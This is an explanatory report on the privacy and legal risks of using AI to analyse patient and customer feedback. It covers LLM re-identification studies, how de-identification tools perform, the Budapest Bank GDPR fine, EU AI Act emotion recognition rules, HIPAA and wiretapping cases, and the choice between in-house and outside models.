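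In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) avoided that problem by generating 822 interviews from the public details of real people whose names they knew. The best models named the right person in about 48% of the interviews. The researchers then masked the remaining names, such as those of places and organisations, in a sample of interviews that models had traced. Of these, 85.3% could still be traced by at least one model. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones worked better, halving the average accuracy. Turning off web search also helped, but three models still identified 15% to 28% of the interviews from what they had learned in training.

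Strangers would find it much harder to identify the writer of a typical feedback comment than the people in these interviews. The interviewees' answers ran to about 800 words per interview, compared with 17 words for the average comment at Alexandra Hospital, and every interviewee had a public web page. A long complaint letter with dates and a diagnosis gives a model far more clues to the writer's identity than a short comment does. The people best placed to trace a short comment are those who already hold the records, such as a ward clerk who can match a complaint about a cancelled scan to a list of cancelled scans.

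Writing style can also identify an author. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, combined measurements of style with a language model's reasoning to match news articles to their authors with high accuracy. Rewriting the articles based on the model's explanations made the authors harder to identify. News articles are long, and a comparison requires other texts by the same person, so the risk in feedback is greatest for people who write often, such as a bank customer who has signed several complaints and then answers an "anonymous" survey.

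### What removing identifying details achieves

Krčo and colleagues tested 12 tools that remove personal details from text. They used a language model to write medical appointment transcripts, chatbot conversations and meeting transcripts about invented people with realistic American backgrounds. After each tool cleaned the texts, GPT-4.1 tried to recover the details. They counted a person as re-identified if GPT-4.1 recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other details to leave fewer than five matching people in the United States.

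| Tool | Details stated plainly | Details in an unusual form | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Microsoft Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio (free, from Microsoft) | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 with a redaction prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Average of all tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

These rates are higher than a hospital should expect for its own comments, because the researchers chose people whose details made them easy to single out. The weakness with implied details still matters for feedback, because patients tell stories that can contain them. For example, "My husband's parishioners sent flowers" reveals his job without naming it. Azure's tool reduced the risk most but often deleted harmless words that a sentiment model may need.

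A tool that works on one kind of text can also fail on another. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test on nurses' notes in which a model trained on other medical records found 39% of the names, while tools that used dictionaries of names found 97%. At those rates, in 2,000 comments that each contained one name, the model would miss 1,220 names and the dictionary-based tools about 60. Staff can find out how well a tool works on their own comments only by checking a sample of them.

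EU data protection law covers pseudonymous data, which someone with extra information could link back to a person, but not anonymous data. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this distinction to comments that the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected from the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. The Board had replaced the writers' names with codes before sending the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that an opinion is personal data about its author, but that coded comments may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the writers. The Board still had to tell the writers that Deloitte would receive their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. A hospital that replaces patients' names with codes before sending their comments to a software company may therefore reduce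 the company's legal duties, but the hospital must still meet its own.

### The Budapest Bank case

Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls, and from May 2018 to September 2021 it used software to score them. The software detected key words, silences and people talking over each other, and measured the speed, volume and tone of speech, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022), a law firm's note on the case.

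The Hungarian data protection authority summarises the procedure on the website of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings EU regulators together (*Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022)). Each night the software analysed the new recordings, guessed each caller's emotional state and ranked callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Employees chose people from the list, and customer service phoned them to ask what was wrong. The bank stored the results with the recordings for 45 days.

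The bank did not tell callers about the analysis. Its privacy notice mentioned only quality assurance and the prevention of complaints. The bank said that explaining the software would make the introduction to each call too long. Callers could not object, because the system could not leave anyone out. The authority found that the bank had known this when it planned the system. Each call also had a number that staff could link to a customer, although the bank argued that the software stored no identifiable data.

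Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organisation needs one of six legal bases to use personal data. The bank relied on its "legitimate interests" in keeping customers and working more efficiently. That basis requires an organisation to weigh its interests against the effects on people, and the authority found that the bank had not done this properly. CEE Legal Matters' *Record GDPR Fine by the Hungarian Data Protection Authority* adds that an organisation can't fall back on legitimate interests just because no other basis fits. The bank's impact assessment classed the analysis as high-risk but offered no real way to reduce the risk.

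The authority doubted that the software could judge emotions accurately, according to DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* (2022). This counted against the bank, because an intrusion on privacy is hard to justify if it doesn't achieve its purpose. Voice models have since performed poorly on real calls, which supports the authority's doubt. The bank also used the software's scores to measure staff performance, with no safeguards for the staff.

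In February 2022 the authority fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000. It ordered the bank to stop analysing callers' emotions and to continue the rest of the processing only if it complied with the GDPR. A court later upheld the decision, according to the Hungarian lawyers Liber and Bereczki (2025, in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*). In May 2026 the fine was still the largest under the GDPR in Hungary, according to *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2026), a guide from the law firm CMS. It works out at about €16,000 for each of the 40 months of scoring. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

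The authority did not rule that analysing calls with AI is unlawful in itself, but it left little room for scoring callers' emotions. The same law firm's earlier note, *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine*, reports that the authority hinted that only informed, freely given consent would suffice. DLA Piper says this is permitted only in rare cases, such as some treatment of patients. Chambers' *The Current Regulatory Framework for AI-driven Voice Analytics* argues that a company that documented the risks properly would find them so high that the analysis would be nearly impossible to justify. Regulators in other countries don't have to follow the decision. The Hungarian authority recently reviewed how banks use AI, including how they check their models' accuracy.

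### The same duties for written comments

Most of Budapest Bank's failures were unrelated to audio, and a hospital or another bank could repeat them with written comments. A bank that scores complaints will usually rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis, as Budapest Bank did, and must weigh those interests properly against customers' interests and rights. A public hospital will usually rely on its public task of providing care.

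Health data need a further justification, and legitimate interests does not qualify. A hospital can normally use the exception for managing health services. A bank has more difficulty, because customers mention illness without being asked. Someone who writes "I missed the payment because I was in hospital with depression" has given the bank health data, and software that labels the writer "vulnerable: mental health" creates more. The bank then usually needs the person's explicit consent or a specific exception in national law. One UK exception lets firms use health data without consent, in limited circumstances, to protect the finances of people at risk. Labelling only the topic and tone of a complaint is easier to justify than inferring a diagnosis.

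Organisations must also tell people about the analysis, normally when they give their comments. A sentence on the feedback form can do this if it mentions the software and how the organisation will use the labels. Notice is harder to give when an organisation collects reviews or posts from other websites, as Samaritans Radar did with tweets. The GDPR still requires notice unless giving it would take disproportionate effort.

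People must be able to object before the software runs. According to the law firm's note on Budapest Bank, an objection after a one-off analysis is worthless because the analysis has already happened. A survey can offer an opt-out box, and a phone menu an opt-out option. Lewis Silkin reports that the Hungarian authority treated call-backs meant to keep customers as marketing. People have an absolute right to refuse marketing, so a bank that uses scores to win back unhappy customers can't override their objections.

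An impact assessment is compulsory when the processing is likely to create a high risk for people. A monthly chart of ward comments may not reach that level, but a system that scores every caller or searches patients' messages for signs of suicide risk almost certainly does. The assessment should state how often the software makes mistakes and for whom, because the organisation needs this information to weigh the risk.

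Lawyers disagree about whether a ranked call-back list is an automated decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports that the Hungarian data protection authority found the ranking to be such a decision because it influenced the staff, a conclusion the firm calls questionable. The authority's own summary does not list Article 22 among the breaches, and other commentators understand the authority to have found that the article did not apply because the software decided nothing.

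In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit-scoring firm SCHUFA that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it when deciding, for instance, whether to grant a loan. Missing out on a courtesy call because of a score is probably not serious enough to count, but a vulnerability score that determines who gets help with debt might be, if staff simply follow it. In the UK, a 2025 Act loosened the rule on automated decisions but kept tighter limits on those that use health data.

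### Emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties that depend on what the software analyses. Article 3 defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, meaning data from their physical or behavioural characteristics. The sound of a voice can count as biometric data. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned uses of AI, the ban on emotion recognition at work does not cover inferring emotion from written text, because the text is not biometric data. The way someone types can be biometric, so software that guessed a customer's mood from their keystrokes would count as emotion recognition.

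If software analyses only the words of a call transcript, the natural reading is that it isn't emotion recognition, even though the words came from a recorded voice. If it also uses pitch or pauses, it probably is. A bank that buys call analysis therefore needs to know which signals the product uses, and the term "sentiment score" on the supplier's website doesn't identify them.

Staff have stronger protection than customers. Since February 2025 the Act has banned inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the Commission's guidelines, for example, the ban covers a call centre that tracks its employees' anger but not one that tracks its customers' anger. A bank that scores callers' emotions therefore has to keep the software from scoring the adviser on the same call. Budapest Bank's scoring of its staff would probably be illegal under the Act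 today, however well the bank documented it.

The rules for customers have changed in the past year. National Law Review reports that an amendment known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Emotion recognition is on the Act's high-risk list, so suppliers and users have another year before they must meet its requirements on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight. The amendment did not delay the duty to tell people. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's note, confirms that the Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. One of them requires organisations to inform anyone exposed to an emotion recognition system. These were the rules in December 2026:

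| What the software scores | Customers and patients | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Sound of the voice | Legal, but the organisation must tell them; high-risk duties start in December 2027 | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Words only | Outside the emotion recognition rules; the GDPR applies | Outside the ban; high-risk duties start in December 2027 if the scores help evaluate workers |

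The high-risk list also covers software that monitors or evaluates workers, whatever signals it uses. A manager who ranks advisers by the sentiment of their call transcripts avoids the ban but will still face the high-risk duties. The list also includes software that triages emergency patients, which could cover a system that sorts urgent messages in an emergency department. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the expected date for the whole Act to apply. The largest fines, for banned uses, are €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, far more than Budapest Bank paid.

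### US health privacy and wiretapping law

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), lets a hospital use patients' information to assess and improve its own services without asking each patient for permission. The hospital can also give comments to an outside company if the company first signs a contract, called a business associate agreement, that limits what it may do with them. A manager who pastes comments into a personal chatbot account usually has no such contract and may be breaking the law.

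A hospital can avoid these rules by removing identifying details first. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* explains that HIPAA offers two ways to do this. Under the "safe harbor" method, the hospital removes a fixed list of details, including names, phone numbers and all dates except the year. It would have to delete "Christmas Day" from the comment about the twins but could keep "lupus". The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the patient, which would be difficult to claim if a midwife recognised the story.

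Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk of identifying someone is very small. *Decoding the hallmarks of GLP-1RA weight-loss super-responders*, a study of weight-loss drugs, used records certified this way. The people who prepared them moved each patient's dates back by a random 1 to 31 days, grouped everyone aged 89 or over, and replaced the names in doctors' notes with invented ones. The shifted dates keep the order of events, which researchers need. In feedback, this would show that a patient waited nine days without revealing the actual dates.

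The Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act, not HIPAA, governs how banks share customers' information. It allows them to use outside suppliers under contracts that restrict what the suppliers do with the data.

Recorded calls bring a separate legal risk because US wiretapping laws let people sue over eavesdropping. Federal law generally allows recording if one person on the call agrees, so the company's own agreement is usually enough. California and several other states require everyone's agreement, and Californians can claim $5,000 for each violation. The dispute in AI cases is whether the software company is a tool, like a tape recorder, or a third party listening in. A message that a call "may be recorded for quality purposes" doesn't clearly tell callers that another company's AI will analyse it.

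In 2025 a patient sued Heartland Dental, which supports dental practices across the United States, and its phone supplier RingCentral. She alleged that RingCentral's AI had transcribed and analysed patients' calls without their consent. Federal law exempts equipment that a phone company uses in the ordinary course of its business, so a claim like this depends partly on whether AI analysis has become an ordinary part of phone service.

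Banks face similar claims through their suppliers. A customer of the US bank Capital One sued Amazon Web Services, which provided the bank's call-centre software, and a federal judge allowed the case to proceed in 2024. In 2025 another judge allowed a case against Google over AI supplied to the call centres of companies such as Verizon. The judge reasoned that it was enough that Google could technically use the calls for its own purposes, whereas other courts have asked whether the supplier actually did so. Neither ruling found that the company had broken the law, but both give banks a reason to insist on contracts that bar suppliers from using calls to train or improve their products.

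### Running the model in-house or sending comments out

Privacy rules barred the Norwegian team of Norman and colleagues from using an outside service, so they ran everything on their own secure system. Their fine-tuned model needed only modest computing power, and most of the resources went into labelling comments by hand. They published their examples of misclassified comments as paraphrased English translations so that nobody could search for the original words.

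A US team made the opposite choice and sent patient comments to OpenAI. In *Large Language Models for Patient Comments Multi-Label Classification*, Sakai, Lam and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, to sort 1,089 comments from a New Jersey hospital into ten topics. Before sending the comments, they wrote rules to mask names, dates, phone numbers, addresses and other identifiers on HIPAA's list, along with the names of doctors and nearby hospitals, and checked a sample by hand. The service they used does not train on customers' data. The model needed no labelled examples and did better than the older methods they tried.

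Masking can remove information the hospital wants. With staff names removed, for example, the software can't show a ward manager which nurse patients keep thanking. Rules like these also remove only what they are written to find, so a story about twins and lupus would go through unchanged.

| | Model in-house | Mask details, then use an outside service | Outside service under contract, no masking |
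|---|---|---|---|
| What leaves the organisation | Nothing | The story and any details the tool missed | Everything |
| Main cost | Labelling comments, and staff to run the model | Checking the masking | Negotiating and policing the contract |
| Can staff contact the writer? | Yes | Yes, if the organisation keeps the key | Yes |

The two safeguards can also be combined. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* describes a system for testing AI on patients' messages that removed identifying details and kept the messages inside the hospital's network, because the team didn't want to rely on removal alone. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* describes a similar arrangement in the UK, where researchers work on de-identified records inside a secure system.

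In-house models have become easier to justify on accuracy. On the Nepali benchmark, a fine-tuned model tied with the leading commercial ones when there were three labels. But using an in-house model only avoids sharing data outside the organisation. Callers to Budapest Bank would have been just as uninformed if the software had run in-house, and a hospital that keeps named comments and their scores on its own system still has to control which staff can read them.

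How much of this work is necessary depends on the purpose of the analysis. A hospital that wants only a monthly total for each ward can delete names and patient numbers before the software runs, and keep no link to the writers. A bank that wants to call unhappy customers back needs that link, so it has to tell customers about the scoring, let them refuse it, and delete the scores once the calls are done.
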